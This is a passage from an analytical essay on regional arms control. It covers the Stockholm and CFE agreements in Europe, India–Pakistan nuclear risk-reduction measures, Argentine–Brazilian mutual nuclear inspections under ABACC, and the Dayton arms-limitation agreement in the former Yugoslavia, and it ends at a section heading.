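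The *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986) obliged states in the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), which had produced the Helsinki accords, to give 42 days' notice of any exercise with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. They also had to invite observers to exercises with at least 17,000 troops. They could not hold an exercise of more than 40,000 troops unless they had announced it in a calendar the year before, or one of more than 75,000 unless they had announced it two years ahead. The Helsinki rules had been voluntary, and states had followed them inconsistently.

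The document also gave any state that suspected an unannounced exercise the right to name an area and inspect it. The other government had to answer within 24 hours and admit the inspectors within 36. Up to four inspectors then had two days to inspect the area, on the ground or from the air. The host could object that the request was groundless, but the objection could not delay the visit. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country. The Soviet Union had never before let foreigners inspect its conventional forces on its own territory by right.

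Several differences from Vienna helped. The Stockholm rules applied from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains, so they covered France and the European part of the Soviet Union. They did not require anyone to cut forces. They also did not depend on knowing how many soldiers a country had, only how many were in an exercise, which is much easier to count. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*, NATO gave up the yearly exchange of data it had wanted on the size and location of forces, and accepted higher thresholds for notice than it had sought.

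Politics still had a good deal to do with the Stockholm agreement. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, was promising more openness, and the delegates did most of the serious bargaining in the last three weeks. The agreement shows that rivals can agree on intrusive measures without a political settlement, since Germany remained divided for another four years. Given Gorbachev's role, it does not show that a well-designed agenda can succeed against an unwilling government.

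In 1990 the same states expanded these rules into the Vienna Document, which added the yearly exchange of military information that NATO had failed to get. They have updated it several times, most recently in 2011.

### The treaty of 1990

The Soviet Union, which had the most to lose from equal limits, then stopped resisting them. Gorbachev conceded that NATO might reasonably see the larger Soviet forces as a threat, and that the side with more should cut more. In December 1988 he told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would unilaterally cut its armed forces by 500,000 and withdraw 50,000 men and six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. Talks on a treaty opened in Vienna in March 1989. By the time 22 states signed it in Paris on 19 November 1990, the Berlin Wall had fallen, Germany had reunified, and the Warsaw Pact was breaking up.

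The negotiators limited weapons instead of soldiers. A tank is easier to define than a combat soldier and harder to hide. They chose five types of weapon that an army would need for a surprise attack: tanks, artillery, armoured combat vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Each side could have 20,000 tanks between the Atlantic and the Urals, with no more than 16,500 in active units, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)*. The rest had to go into designated storage sites. No single country could hold more than about a third of the total, which limited the Soviet Union even within its own alliance.

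France took part this time. Its negotiators persuaded the others not to name the alliances in the text, which refers to two "groups" of states and binds each state separately. The obligations therefore survived when the Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991. After the Soviet Union broke up, its successor states west of the Urals divided its allowance among themselves.

Each government gave the others a detailed inventory of its weapons and their locations, and inspectors checked the inventories and watched the destruction. The old dispute over data briefly resumed at the signing, when Soviet figures were lower than Western officials expected. Soviet officers explained that they had destroyed, exported or converted more than 4,000 tanks since 1989, and had sent another 8,000 to Asia or to depots beyond the Urals, where the treaty did not apply. Western governments were annoyed, with some reason. But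 they had the right to inspect what remained, which they had lacked during the MBFR talks, and the dispute did not stop the treaty.

By the end of 1995, the parties had destroyed or converted more than 52,000 weapons to make the cuts the treaty required by then. Simonet (2025) puts the total after twenty years, including further reductions, at more than 72,000, with more than 5,500 inspections. Neither total measures the treaty's effect exactly, because NATO countries mostly scrapped their oldest equipment and a bankrupt Soviet Union would have had to shrink its army anyway. The treaty made the cuts visible and limited how far they could be reversed.

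The treaty also survived some breaches without any party leaving. Negotiators had set lower limits for the northern and southern edges of the zone, known as the "flanks", to prevent a build-up there. Russia, which was fighting a war in Chechnya, exceeded them. The parties relaxed the flank limits in May 1996, and Russia then exceeded the new ones too, though the Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty* notes that Russia stayed within its overall totals. A 1998 American report found five former Soviet states in breach of the treaty but judged that the violations were not militarily significant.

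### The adapted treaty and the Istanbul promises

In March 1999 Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO. The treaty had placed them in the opposite group, so its two equal halves no longer corresponded to anything. In November 1999, at a summit in Istanbul, the parties signed an adapted treaty that gave each country its own ceiling and allowed new members to join. The Arms Control Association (2000) published these figures for NATO:

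| Weapon | Held in January 1999 | Proposed national ceilings, added up | Old limit with the three new members | NATO limit, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 16,540 | 19,096 | 22,664 | 20,000 |
| Artillery | 16,403 | 19,529 | 21,503 | 20,000 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 25,185 | 31,787 | 35,039 | 30,000 |
| Attack helicopters | 1,367 | 2,269 | 2,288 | 2,000 |
| Combat aircraft | 4,587 | 7,273 | 7,532 | 6,800 |

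NATO countries already held fewer weapons than the adapted treaty's ceilings would have allowed, so ratifying it would have put them at very little military disadvantage. The treaty offered Russia some assurance that a larger NATO would not build up forces close to its borders.

At the same summit Russia promised to withdraw its forces from Moldova by the end of 2002. They were in Transdniestria, which had broken away from Moldova after a short war in 1992. Russia also promised to close two of its four bases in Georgia by July 2001 and negotiate with Georgia over the other two. NATO governments then said they would not ratify the adapted treaty until Russia had kept these promises, so its entry into force depended on the withdrawals.

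### The arguments over linkage

NATO's case was stronger than the word "linkage" suggests. The original treaty already barred a party from stationing forces on another party's territory without its consent. Moldova and Georgia were small states with Russian soldiers inside their borders, and as parties to the treaty they had more to gain from this clause than from any limit on tanks. Russia had also made its promises at the summit where it signed the adapted treaty. Ratifying regardless would have rewarded Russia for keeping only the parts of the bargain that suited it, and shown Moldova and Georgia that NATO treated their consent as negotiable.

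Russia answered that the promises were political undertakings to two neighbours and not part of the treaty. It ratified the adapted treaty in 2004 and complained that NATO was inventing conditions. It had removed its heavy weapons from Moldova by the end of 2001. By the end of 2007 it had left three of its four bases in Georgia, and it said it had closed the fourth, in the breakaway region of Abkhazia, though Georgia disputed this. Fewer than 2,000 soldiers stayed in Moldova, and Russia described them as peacekeepers and guards for an old ammunition dump. It objected in turn to NATO's enlargement in 2004 to include Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia, which had not joined the CFE treaty, so its limits did not apply on their territory. Russia also said that American plans for bases in Romania and Bulgaria breached the treaty.

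Kühn (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is (Almost) Dead*, faults Russia and the United States for habitually linking disputes. Russia, for example, tied short-range nuclear weapons to American missile defences. On the conventional treaty, Kühn advises governments that do not accept the role of Russian "peacekeeping forces" in Georgia and Moldova not to make the future of arms control depend on those forces.

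That is good tactical advice, though it leaves Moldova with nothing. The pressure did some good in Georgia, where Russia left bases it had held since Soviet times. But it worked only as long as Russia wanted the adapted treaty more than a foothold in Transdniestria. As the Russian economy recovered and NATO grew, Moscow had less to gain from a treaty that NATO might never ratify. NATO governments had not prepared for the possibility that Russia would also give up the old treaty, along with the inspections they valued.

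### From suspension to withdrawal

On 14 July 2007 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would suspend its participation in the treaty after 150 days. As conditions for its return, Russia wanted NATO members to ratify the adapted treaty, reduce their allowances and accept tighter rules on temporary deployments. It also wanted the four new members to join the treaty and the flank limits on its own forces to end. In December it stopped sending data and receiving inspectors.

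NATO countries kept sending Russia their data until 2011. By then their condition for ratifying had become unachievable, because Russia had fought a war with Georgia in August 2008, recognised the breakaway regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent, and kept troops in both. Russia continued to attend the treaty's Joint Consultative Group, where members discussed disputes over compliance, until March 2015. It formally withdrew from the treaty on 7 November 2023, in the second year of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and NATO announced the same day that its members would suspend the treaty. By 2025 the only parties that had neither left nor suspended it were Armenia and Azerbaijan, which had fought two wars against each other since the Soviet Union broke up.

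### Testing the vicious circle

Douglas argued that arms control and a settlement of Eastern Europe's conflicts must each wait for the other. The treaty's history supports only part of this argument.

The treaty worked for seventeen years, from its signing to Russia's suspension, without a settlement in Moldova, Georgia or Nagorno-Karabakh, the territory that Armenia and Azerbaijan were fighting over. It entered into force in 1992, during the fighting in Moldova's Transdniestria region and the war between Armenia and Azerbaijan, and while Georgia's conflicts with Abkhazia and South Ossetia were unsettled. The parties destroyed their 52,000 weapons in those same years. The treaty worked because the larger conflict, between NATO and the Soviet Union, had been largely settled in 1990, and because for most of those seventeen years nobody made the rest of the system depend on settling the smaller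 ones.

The other half of the circle is doubtful too. Seventeen years of inspections moved none of these conflicts far towards a settlement, and they should have helped at least one if the problem was a lack of transparency. This is not a fair test, though, because inspectors could seldom enter the separatist regions, and the weapons there often belonged to forces that no treaty party would answer for. Douglas reports the same gap in Crimea, where no inspector had gone since Russia annexed it in 2014. With Russia out of the CFE system, its inspections could take place only on Ukraine's side, which explains why Ukraine was sceptical when Germany proposed new talks in 2016.

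This circular problem therefore explains why nobody could replace the treaty after 2014 better than why the treaty failed. Governments had created the problem themselves by tying ratification to troop withdrawals, and Russia made it harder to escape by seizing territory.

The rival explanation is that the treaty depended on Russian weakness and would have ended when Russia recovered. Kühn argues that Moscow cooperated around 1990 because economic pressure left it little choice, and that it was dissatisfied with the resulting order. Under Putin, it turned to rebuilding its army and consolidating its influence over its neighbours, which was partly incompatible with cooperative arms control. He also notes that Washington lost interest in cooperating with Russia after September 2001. The HCSS study places Russia's 2007 suspension of the treaty in a wider retreat from arms control that began in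 the United States, with the Senate's rejection of the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999 and the withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

*Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (Lippert, 2025) compares 22 European agreements since the First World War. Agreements that involved rival great powers and limited national arsenals tended to fail. The CFE treaty had both features and the adapted version would have kept them, which suggests that it would still have been at risk if ratified. However, the cases are few and very different, and the comparison does not show which feature caused the failures. Lippert also blames the war in Ukraine largely on the failure to revise and replace such agreements. That goes too far, since Russia's dissatisfaction could have caused both that failure and the war.

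The evidence on whether Russia still wanted the treaty in 2007 is mixed. It had ratified in 2004, demanded that NATO ratify too, and stayed in the consultative group for eight more years, which suggests that it still wanted some version of the treaty. But it also asked to be free of the flank limits, which restricted the forces it could keep near Georgia, and it invaded Georgia the following summer. If NATO had ratified in about 2004, inspections would probably have continued for some years longer, and the Baltic states might have accepted limits. It is hard to believe that the treaty would have survived the annexation of Crimea, since a government prepared to take a neighbour's territory would also have been prepared to turn away inspectors.

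Nobody had linked the Vienna Document to troop withdrawals, and it kept working longer than the CFE treaty, although Russia blocked attempts to modernise it. In February 2022 Ukraine used the document's procedure for unusual military activity to ask Russia to explain the troops gathering along the Ukrainian border. Russia did not answer. Commercial satellite images had publicly shown the troops for weeks.

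## India and Pakistan

Indian and Pakistani experts last met in December 2012 to discuss reducing the risk of war, but some of the measures their dialogue produced still operate. The two countries have fought since then, most seriously in May 2025, yet on 1 January 2026 their diplomats exchanged lists of nuclear sites that neither side may attack, as they had done every New Year's Day since 1992.

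India and Pakistan have contested Kashmir since they became independent in 1947, and a ceasefire line, the Line of Control, divides it between them. Both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and neither has joined the NPT.

### The pledge of 1988

In June 1981 Israeli jets bombed Osirak, an unfinished reactor in Iraq. Pakistan feared that India would do the same to its uranium enrichment plant. According to *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (Mehmood, 2024), Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist warned his Indian counterpart in 1983 that Pakistan would answer any such raid by striking nuclear facilities in Mumbai. India was worried too, because the United States was supplying Pakistan with F-16 fighters that could reach Indian sites (Akhtar and Neog, 2024, *Through the Sands of Time*).

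In December 1985 Pakistan's president, Zia-ul-Haq, and India's prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, publicly promised not to attack each other's nuclear sites. Their officials took three rounds of talks to turn the promise into a written agreement. Pakistan wanted a clause on regular contacts but dropped it because India suspected it would lead to inspections, which Pakistan had long proposed. The two governments signed the agreement on 31 December 1988.

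The *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988), available from NTI, has three short articles. Each side must refrain from any action "aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" the other's nuclear installations, which include reactors, enrichment plants and large stores of radioactive material. Every 1 January, each must tell the other the latitude and longitude of its sites. The agreement has no inspections, no committee and no expiry date.

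The lists are secret, but those of 1999 later became public. Mehmood found that they gave coordinates only to the nearest minute, about two kilometres, and were vague in other ways too. They therefore place a site only within a circle three to six kilometres in radius, which is too imprecise for aiming a missile but good enough for an air force to know where not to bomb. Mehmood also argues that each side may choose which sites to list. That is a generous reading of the text, though neither government has publicly accused the other of breaking the agreement by leaving sites out.

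### Lahore and the measures that followed

In February 1999 the two prime ministers met in Lahore, and their foreign secretaries signed a memorandum with eight commitments. According to NTI's *Lahore Declaration* (1999), the two sides would discuss their nuclear doctrines, notify each other of ballistic missile tests and nuclear accidents, and conclude an agreement on incidents at sea. They would also improve their hotlines and review existing confidence-building measures. Experts were to settle the details by mid-1999. By then Pakistani troops had crossed the Line of Control near Kargil, and the two countries were at war.

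Talks resumed in 2004, after another long military standoff, and produced three nuclear measures in four years. The first was a hotline between the foreign secretaries, and the second was an agreement on missile tests. These tests had caused arguments because the Lahore memorandum promised notice without a procedure for giving it. In March 2003, for example, Pakistan complained that India had tested a missile unannounced, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The 2005 agreement, which India's Ministry of External Affairs published as *Agreement on Pre-Notification of Flight Testing of Ballistic Missiles*, supplied the procedure, including a short standard form.

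The third measure was the 2007 *Agreement on Reducing the Risk from Accidents Relating to Nuclear Weapons* (India's Ministry of External Affairs), which requires each side to report immediately any accident with its weapons that could spread fallout across the border or start a nuclear war. Much of the record in the table comes from *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* (2024) by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank.

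| Measure | What each side must do | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attack pledge, 1988 | Leave nuclear sites alone and exchange lists every 1 January | 35 exchanges in a row by January 2026 |
| Military operations hotline, re-established 1990 | Keep a line open between the officers who direct operations | Used to agree the ceasefire of May 2025 |
| Foreign secretaries' hotline, 2004 | Keep a line open for urgent contact | No known use in a crisis up to 2024 |
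| Notice of missile tests, 2005 | Give three days' notice before a five-day launch window, and keep launch sites 40 km from the border | Usually followed, but India gave no notice of a submarine missile test in 2016 |
| Nuclear accidents, 2007 | Report serious accidents immediately | No accident has tested it; extended in 2012 and again in 2017, to 2022 |

### Talks tied to Kashmir and terrorism

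The Lahore memorandum described settling all outstanding issues, including Kashmir, as essential to peace. After 2004, confidence-building measures were one of eight subjects in a "composite dialogue" that also covered Kashmir and terrorism. When the two governments stopped the dialogue, the arms control experts stopped meeting as well.

India says it cannot hold normal talks with a government that shelters the groups attacking it. Pakistan says Kashmir is the source of the violence, and that a dialogue confined to hotlines and missile tests would make Indian control of most of the territory permanent. Both governments have reasons for tying arms control to these disputes, but India's condition means that a few gunmen can end a negotiation between two nuclear powers. Indian officials would answer that the Pakistani army has backed some of these groups, and if so, Pakistan could keep the talks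 going by restraining them.

After gunmen from Pakistan killed more than 160 people in Mumbai in November 2008, India suspended the dialogue. The two countries' foreign ministers resumed it in July 2011, according to the Arms Control Association's *India, Pakistan Resume Security Dialogue*. Experts on conventional and nuclear confidence-building measures met in Islamabad that December, and again in New Delhi on 27 and 28 December 2012. *Beyond Incrementalism* (Dalton 2013) reports that both meetings were cordial but produced no new agreements. In 2012 Pakistan proposed early notice of nuclear emergencies and exchanges on nuclear safety, and India replied that existing international conventions covered these subjects.

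The experts have not met since. In August 2014 India cancelled a meeting of foreign secretaries because Pakistan's envoy had met Kashmiri separatists. In December 2015 the two governments agreed to start a new dialogue, and a few weeks later militants attacked an Indian air base at Pathankot.

### China, the missing party

Even without Kashmir, India and Pakistan would have had trouble agreeing on limits, because they measure their forces against different rivals. India plans for war with both Pakistan and China, whose nuclear arsenal is several times larger than India's. SIPRI estimated that India had about 190 warheads at the start of 2026. Pakistan Telegraph's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (2026) quotes SIPRI's finding that India's new weapons are increasingly meant to reach targets throughout China, although planning still covers Pakistan.

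Pakistan plans its defence only against India. Its defence budget is about an eleventh of India's, and many of its cities and main roads lie near the border. It relies on nuclear weapons to make up for its weaker army, so it watches every addition to the Indian arsenal, whichever country the weapons are aimed at.

In 1991 Pakistan proposed a conference with India, China, the Soviet Union and the United States. India and Pakistan would renounce nuclear weapons, under verification, and the other three would promise not to use theirs against either country and to help a victim of attack. India rejected the idea outright. China would have kept its arsenal, so India would have given up its own deterrent in exchange for a Chinese promise. After the 1998 tests Pakistan proposed a bilateral "strategic restraint regime", which would have combined limits on nuclear weapons and missiles with a balance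 of conventional forces and a settlement of Kashmir. India turned that down too. Any ceiling that reassured Pakistan would have left India further behind China.

Pakistan has a good answer to India's argument that it needs its forces to counter China. Mehmood points out that most of India's armed forces have historically faced Pakistan, that the Himalayas separate India from China, and that Delhi and Beijing have working arrangements for managing their border. A missile built for China can also be fired at Pakistan. If India bases its force levels on China's, Pakistan must either accept a growing gap or keep building, and so far it has done the latter.

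Inviting China would not be enough to solve this, because China measures its forces against those of the United States. It has little reason to limit them for India's sake while the United States remains free to expand its own. Each country in the chain can truthfully say that it is arming against a stronger rival, but its forces still threaten its weaker neighbour.

The surviving measures avoid this difficulty because they restrict how India and Pakistan behave towards each other but do not limit the size of their arsenals. India can promise not to bomb Pakistani reactors, or tell Pakistan about a missile test, without weakening itself against China.

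### What survived May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 civilians at Pahalgam, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed the Pakistan-based group Lashkar-e-Taiba and suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, the 1960 agreement that divides the two countries' shared rivers. According to the Indian news site ThePrint, Pakistan replied that it would "exercise the right to hold all bilateral agreements" with India in abeyance, including the Simla Agreement of 1972. Taken literally, that covered the 1988 pledge and the missile notices.

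India struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May, and for four days the two sides attacked each other's military bases with missiles and drones. According to SIPRI, some of the Pakistani air and missile bases that India hit probably have nuclear roles.

On 10 May the head of Pakistani military operations, Major General Kashif Abdullah, called his Indian counterpart, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, on the hotline. India's foreign ministry says the two officers agreed the date, time and wording of the halt in fighting in a call that began at 15:35, according to Open's *The All-Weather Hotline*. They spoke again two days later.

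President Trump had announced the ceasefire first, crediting American mediation. *Modi to Trump* (Kapoor, 2025) reports that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, later told Trump that the two militaries had arranged it directly. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) gives most of the diplomatic credit to the United States. These accounts conflict less than the governments suggest. American pressure may explain why the generals were ready to stop, and the hotline let them agree on the exact time.

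In August 2026 General Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff during the fighting, said that an Indian drone sent to find and destroy radars near Sargodha may have come down on Kirana Hills, a site with links to Pakistan's nuclear programme, after failing to find a target. He denied that India had aimed at the site, according to The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026). Such an accident would not break the pledge, which covers only deliberate damage. Outsiders also cannot tell whether Kirana Hills is on Pakistan's list.

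India and Pakistan exchanged lists of their nuclear installations on schedule on 1 January 2026. Officials in Islamabad gave Pakistan's list to a representative of the Indian High Commission while Indian officials handed over India's list in New Delhi, according to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Annual exchange of lists of nuclear installations and facilities* (2026). Rediff's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations* (2026) described relations as still in a "deep freeze". The two countries also exchanged lists of prisoners that day.

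### Why the routine measures lasted

Akhtar, who works in Lahore, and Neog, who works in New Delhi, credit the pledge's survival to its narrow scope. India proposed in 1994 and again in 1998 that it also cover cities and economic targets, but Pakistan relies partly on threatening such targets to deter India's larger army. Pakistan answered in 1994 that India should also pull back troops and long-range aircraft, and India was not interested. If either government had insisted on its demands, the working pledge could have become another stalled negotiation.

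The yearly exchange also takes little effort, and mid-level officials can carry it out without a meeting between ministers. They hand over the lists at the same time in both capitals, so neither side has to go first.

The 2005 agreement on missile tests shows how much it matters whether an obligation requires a meeting. India and Pakistan can notify each other of a test by sending a form, and they have mostly kept doing so. The agreement also requires them to meet every year to review how it is working, but they have not done this for over a decade. It renews itself every five years, whereas the 2007 agreement on nuclear accidents lapses unless both sides agree to extend it. They extended it in 2017 without talks, when India accepted Pakistan's proposal in a diplomatic note (Dawn, 2017).

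The Indus treaty suggests that being old and technical is not enough to protect an agreement. It had survived three wars before India suspended it. India lies upstream, so suspending the treaty does India little harm but frightens Pakistan a good deal. By contrast, if either country threatened the other by abandoning the pledge not to attack nuclear facilities, it would expose its own reactors to the same danger.

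### The case against them

These measures did not prevent the Kargil war, the standoff of 2001 and 2002, or the fighting of 2019 and 2025, but they were never designed to. Those crises arose from the dispute over Kashmir and from attacks by militants, which hotlines and lists of reactors do not address.

A more damaging criticism is that the measures survive because they require so little. Dalton argued elsewhere that the banality of the exchange suggests it has little practical meaning for peace in the region. Since 1998, fear of retaliation would probably have kept both air forces away from reactors even without the agreement. Mehmood replies that the militaries now treat the listed places as off limits and spend less on defending them. Because war plans are secret, this claim rests more on inference than on evidence. The two governments have at least been able to invoke the agreement.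 In May 1998, on the eve of its nuclear tests, Pakistan warned India against a raid it believed was coming, and India responded by reaffirming the agreement.

During the 2002 standoff, Pakistan tested three missiles in quick succession, which alarmed foreign governments as well as India. Neither side did this after the Mumbai attacks or in the 2019 crisis, though the Stimson Center warns that crediting the agreement to give notice of missile tests would overstate its effect. But Pakistan tested a ballistic missile on 3 May 2025, four days before the Indian strikes.

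The hotlines have worked only when someone chose to use them. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. The 2005 agreement on notice of missile tests does not cover cruise missiles, and nobody could have given notice of an accidental launch. A telephone call would have helped, but India's foreign secretary did not make one. Pakistan responded calmly, but the accident happened in peacetime. A similar failure to call during the fighting in May 2025 could have been disastrous.

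Mehmood suggests a joint commission to handle questions about the 1988 pledge, and a separate ban on cyber-attacks against nuclear sites. The ban has become more urgent because, according to SIPRI, both countries used cyber operations in combat for the first time in May 2025. But both proposals would require negotiation, and the two governments have not agreed on a new nuclear measure since 2007.

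## Two regional agreements that lasted: Argentina and Brazil, and the former Yugoslavia

Argentina and Brazil have inspected each other's nuclear plants since the early 1990s. Four states that emerged from Yugoslavia (Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Serbia and Montenegro) inspect each other's heavy weapons under a 1996 agreement, and have destroyed more than 10,000 such weapons. If sequencing disputes, missing parties and linkage break up regional dialogues, agreements that last should be free of them. These two mostly avoided sequencing disputes and missing parties, but both had linkage.

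### Argentina and Brazil: a dam, then reactors

By the 1970s Argentina and Brazil each had a nuclear programme that could have led to a bomb. Both refused to join the NPT, which they saw as unfair to countries without nuclear weapons. They would not accept international inspectors at plants they had built themselves. But they had not fought each other since 1852, and Physics Today's *ABACC to the future* describes them as "rivals rather than mortal enemies".

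Their worst quarrel in that decade was over the Itaipu dam, which Brazil and Paraguay were building on the Paraná river, upstream of Argentina. Argentina feared it would harm a dam of its own. The three governments settled the dispute in October 1979. Seven months later the presidents of Argentina and Brazil, both generals, signed an accord on peaceful nuclear cooperation. It led to modest exchanges of materials and components and did not include inspections.

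In November 1983 Argentina's outgoing military government announced that it could enrich uranium, after first telling Brazil's president privately. Civilian presidents then took office in both countries, Raúl Alfonsín in Argentina that December and José Sarney in Brazil in March 1985, and they began showing each other plants that their countries had kept secret. Sarney toured the Argentine enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in July 1987. He also told Alfonsín that Brazil could enrich uranium before Brazil announced it, and in April 1988 Alfonsín visited the Brazilian navy's enrichment plant at Iperó. Sarney saw an Argentine reprocessing plant at Ezeiza that November.

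A president could not find a hidden bomb programme on a tour, but the engineers who came along could judge roughly how far the neighbour's nuclear work had got. After such a visit, neither country's armed forces could easily argue that the other country must never see the plant.

The next presidents of Argentina and Brazil, Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor, turned the visits into formal inspections. In 1990 Collor publicly closed a shaft that the Brazilian military had dug for nuclear tests. According to the chronology in Nuclear Engineering International, the two presidents' joint declaration that November set up a common system to account for nuclear material, began reciprocal inspections and opened negotiations with the IAEA. In July 1991 they signed an agreement in Guadalajara, Mexico, that limited both countries to peaceful uses of nuclear energy and created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency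 for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

### How neighbours check each other's plants

ABACC has a small permanent staff in Rio de Janeiro and a longer list of inspectors, most of whom work for nuclear organisations in their own countries. Inspectors from each country check the other's plants, so they have the expertise of a rival programme and a reason to be thorough.

The inspectors' work is mostly bookkeeping. Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 1,000 kilograms of enriched uranium, receives 400 and ships out 350. Its books should show 1,050. The inspectors count the containers, weigh some of them and take samples to check how enriched the uranium is. If they find 1,048 kilograms, they have to decide whether measurement error can explain the missing two. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved the material.

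Argentina and Brazil could in theory have agreed to overlook each other's cheating, so their own inspections would not have been enough to reassure other countries. In December 1991 the two governments, ABACC and the IAEA signed an agreement, in force since 1994, under which the IAEA also inspects all nuclear material in both countries. The two agencies coordinate their visits and share some equipment, but each draws its own conclusions. The governments had refused for years to let the IAEA into these plants, and accepted it after they had begun inspecting each other, which neither saw as an imposition.

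### Rapprochement, democracy or design

Democracy, which often gets the credit for this, explains only part of it. Generals settled the dam dispute, signed the 1980 accord and gave the first private warning about enrichment, and civilian presidents later opened the secret plants. Collor and Menem also had economic reasons to go further. They wanted foreign credit and technology, which were harder to get for countries that refused full inspections, and in March 1991 they had joined Paraguay and Uruguay in founding a common market, Mercosur. ABACC describes its creation as part of a long process of building trust, which suggests that relations improved first.

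The IAEA quotes its director general, Rafael Grossi, as saying that ABACC "helped end a potential disastrous nuclear arms race". Grossi is a former Argentine diplomat and the IAEA is ABACC's partner agency, so his praise is not neutral. Brazil had already closed its test shaft by 1991, so ABACC probably confirmed the end of the rivalry more than it caused it.

The agency's design seems to have mattered more afterwards. Jair Bolsonaro and Alberto Fernández, who led Brazil and Argentina from 2019, were on very bad terms, and Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Javier Milei have feuded openly since 2023. The inspections have continued because no president has to decide each year whether to hold them. These quarrels were only a mild test, though, because nobody thought they would lead to war.

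ABACC has some unresolved problems. At its thirtieth anniversary, Grossi noted that Argentina's and Brazil's nuclear programmes had grown significantly and would benefit from safeguards to match. Neither country had then accepted the IAEA's additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. Since 2011 the group of states that controls nuclear exports has accepted the ABACC arrangement as a substitute, which removed one reason to sign. Brazil is also building a nuclear-powered submarine, and inspectors cannot count its fuel in the usual way while it is at sea. The four-party agreement allows special procedures for this, and in 2022 Brazil told the IAEA that it wanted to negotiate them.

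### A limit that applied even without agreement

The war in Bosnia ended with a peace agreement that the United States brokered at Dayton, Ohio, in November 1995. NATO sent about 60,000 troops to enforce it. An annex, the *Agreement on Regional Stabilization*, required the former enemies to negotiate limits on the same five types of weapon as the CFE treaty. The annex also banned all arms imports for 90 days and imports of heavy weapons for up to 180 days.

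The annex also set limits that would apply automatically after 180 days if the talks failed. The Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, then made up of Serbia and Montenegro, could keep 75% of the weapons it held. Croatia and Bosnia could each have a number equal to 30% of Yugoslavia's existing holdings. This 5:2:2 ratio roughly matched their populations. Within Bosnia, two thirds of the allowance would go to the Federation, the part run by Bosniaks and Croats, and one third to the Serb part, Republika Srpska.

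In most of the other talks, a government could prevent any change by objecting. Here an objection would only have brought in the 5:2:2 limits, so stalling gained nothing. The parties signed in Florence on 14 June 1996, just as the time ran out, and their ceilings follow the default ratio in every category. Djokic (2025), in *Subregional Arms Control and Conflict Prevention in the Western Balkans*, lists them:

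| Weapon | Yugoslavia | Croatia | Bosnia: Federation | Bosnia: Republika Srpska |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 1,025 | 410 | 273 | 137 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 850 | 340 | 227 | 113 |
| Artillery of 75 mm and above | 3,750 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Combat aircraft | 155 | 62 | 41 | 21 |
| Attack helicopters | 53 | 21 | 14 | 7 |

These limits left the two sides of the war unequal. Yugoslavia and Republika Srpska together could have 1,162 tanks, against 683 for Croatia and the Federation. But Yugoslavia had to cut its weapons, while the United States was arming and training the Federation's army. As long as NATO troops stood between the armies in Bosnia, the exact balance also mattered less.

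### Inspectors from outside, then without them

The parties destroyed about 6,580 weapons in the first sixteen months and another 2,200 voluntarily by 2006, according to Konstanty and Schreiber (2006). Both were officers on the staff that oversaw the work, so they are more reliable on the numbers than on how much good the cuts did.

A party cannot refuse inspectors at any site it has declared, and the inspectors may wait until they have landed to name which site they want to see. But they need the host's permission to visit an undeclared site. Each year they visit about 15% of the units and depots that hold weapons the agreement limits.

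At first the parties had outside help. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), the successor to the body that produced the Helsinki and Stockholm rules, chaired the negotiations and appointed a representative to settle ambiguities. By 2006 it had also sent 848 assistants from some 30 countries on the inspections. They could explain the text when Serbian and Croatian officers, who had recently been at war, interpreted it differently. Six outside powers, including the United States and Russia, attended the parties' meetings as observers.

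In December 2014 the four states took over the agreement themselves, and foreign officers now attend inspections only as observers. The handover went smoothly. Officials in Bosnia, Serbia and Montenegro told Djokic that the process was uncontested, though they run the agreement and are likely to be proud of it. Inspections have continued since. OSCE's *XIV Review Conference on implementation of Dayton Article IV Agreement takes place* (2024) reported 830 inspections by that November, and OSCE's *Joint statement of the States Parties* (2026) reported 843 by June 2026. That is only thirteen inspections in nineteen months, but the parties have closed many bases, and the number of sites open to inspection has fallen from 254 to 78.

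The agreement has been interrupted once, in the spring of 1999, when Yugoslavia suspended it while NATO was bombing the country over Kosovo. Yugoslavia resumed it soon afterwards.

### Did the limits keep the peace?

Djokic notes that all four countries hold far fewer weapons than the ceilings allow, which may be because of the agreement or because their armies have had little money. The inspectors and diplomats trust each other, and some have worked together for more than ten years. Few politicians or citizens know much about the agreement, and one interviewee said that leaders kept quiet about it to avoid scaring people with the thought of foreign soldiers checking their country's weapons. Djokic concludes that this obscurity has protected the agreement from nationalist politics but has also left it with little influence on them.

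At a meeting for the agreement's thirtieth anniversary, an Albanian diplomat argued that peace had required "more than a political settlement" (Stastoli, in *Statement by Mr. Andris Stastoli, Counsellor, at FSC Security Dialogue*). His argument is reasonable, since in 1996 the settlement was only a few months old and the armies were still large. But NATO troops, and later the hope of joining the European Union, also discouraged another war, and nobody has found a way to separate their effects from those of the inspections.

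### What the ceilings miss

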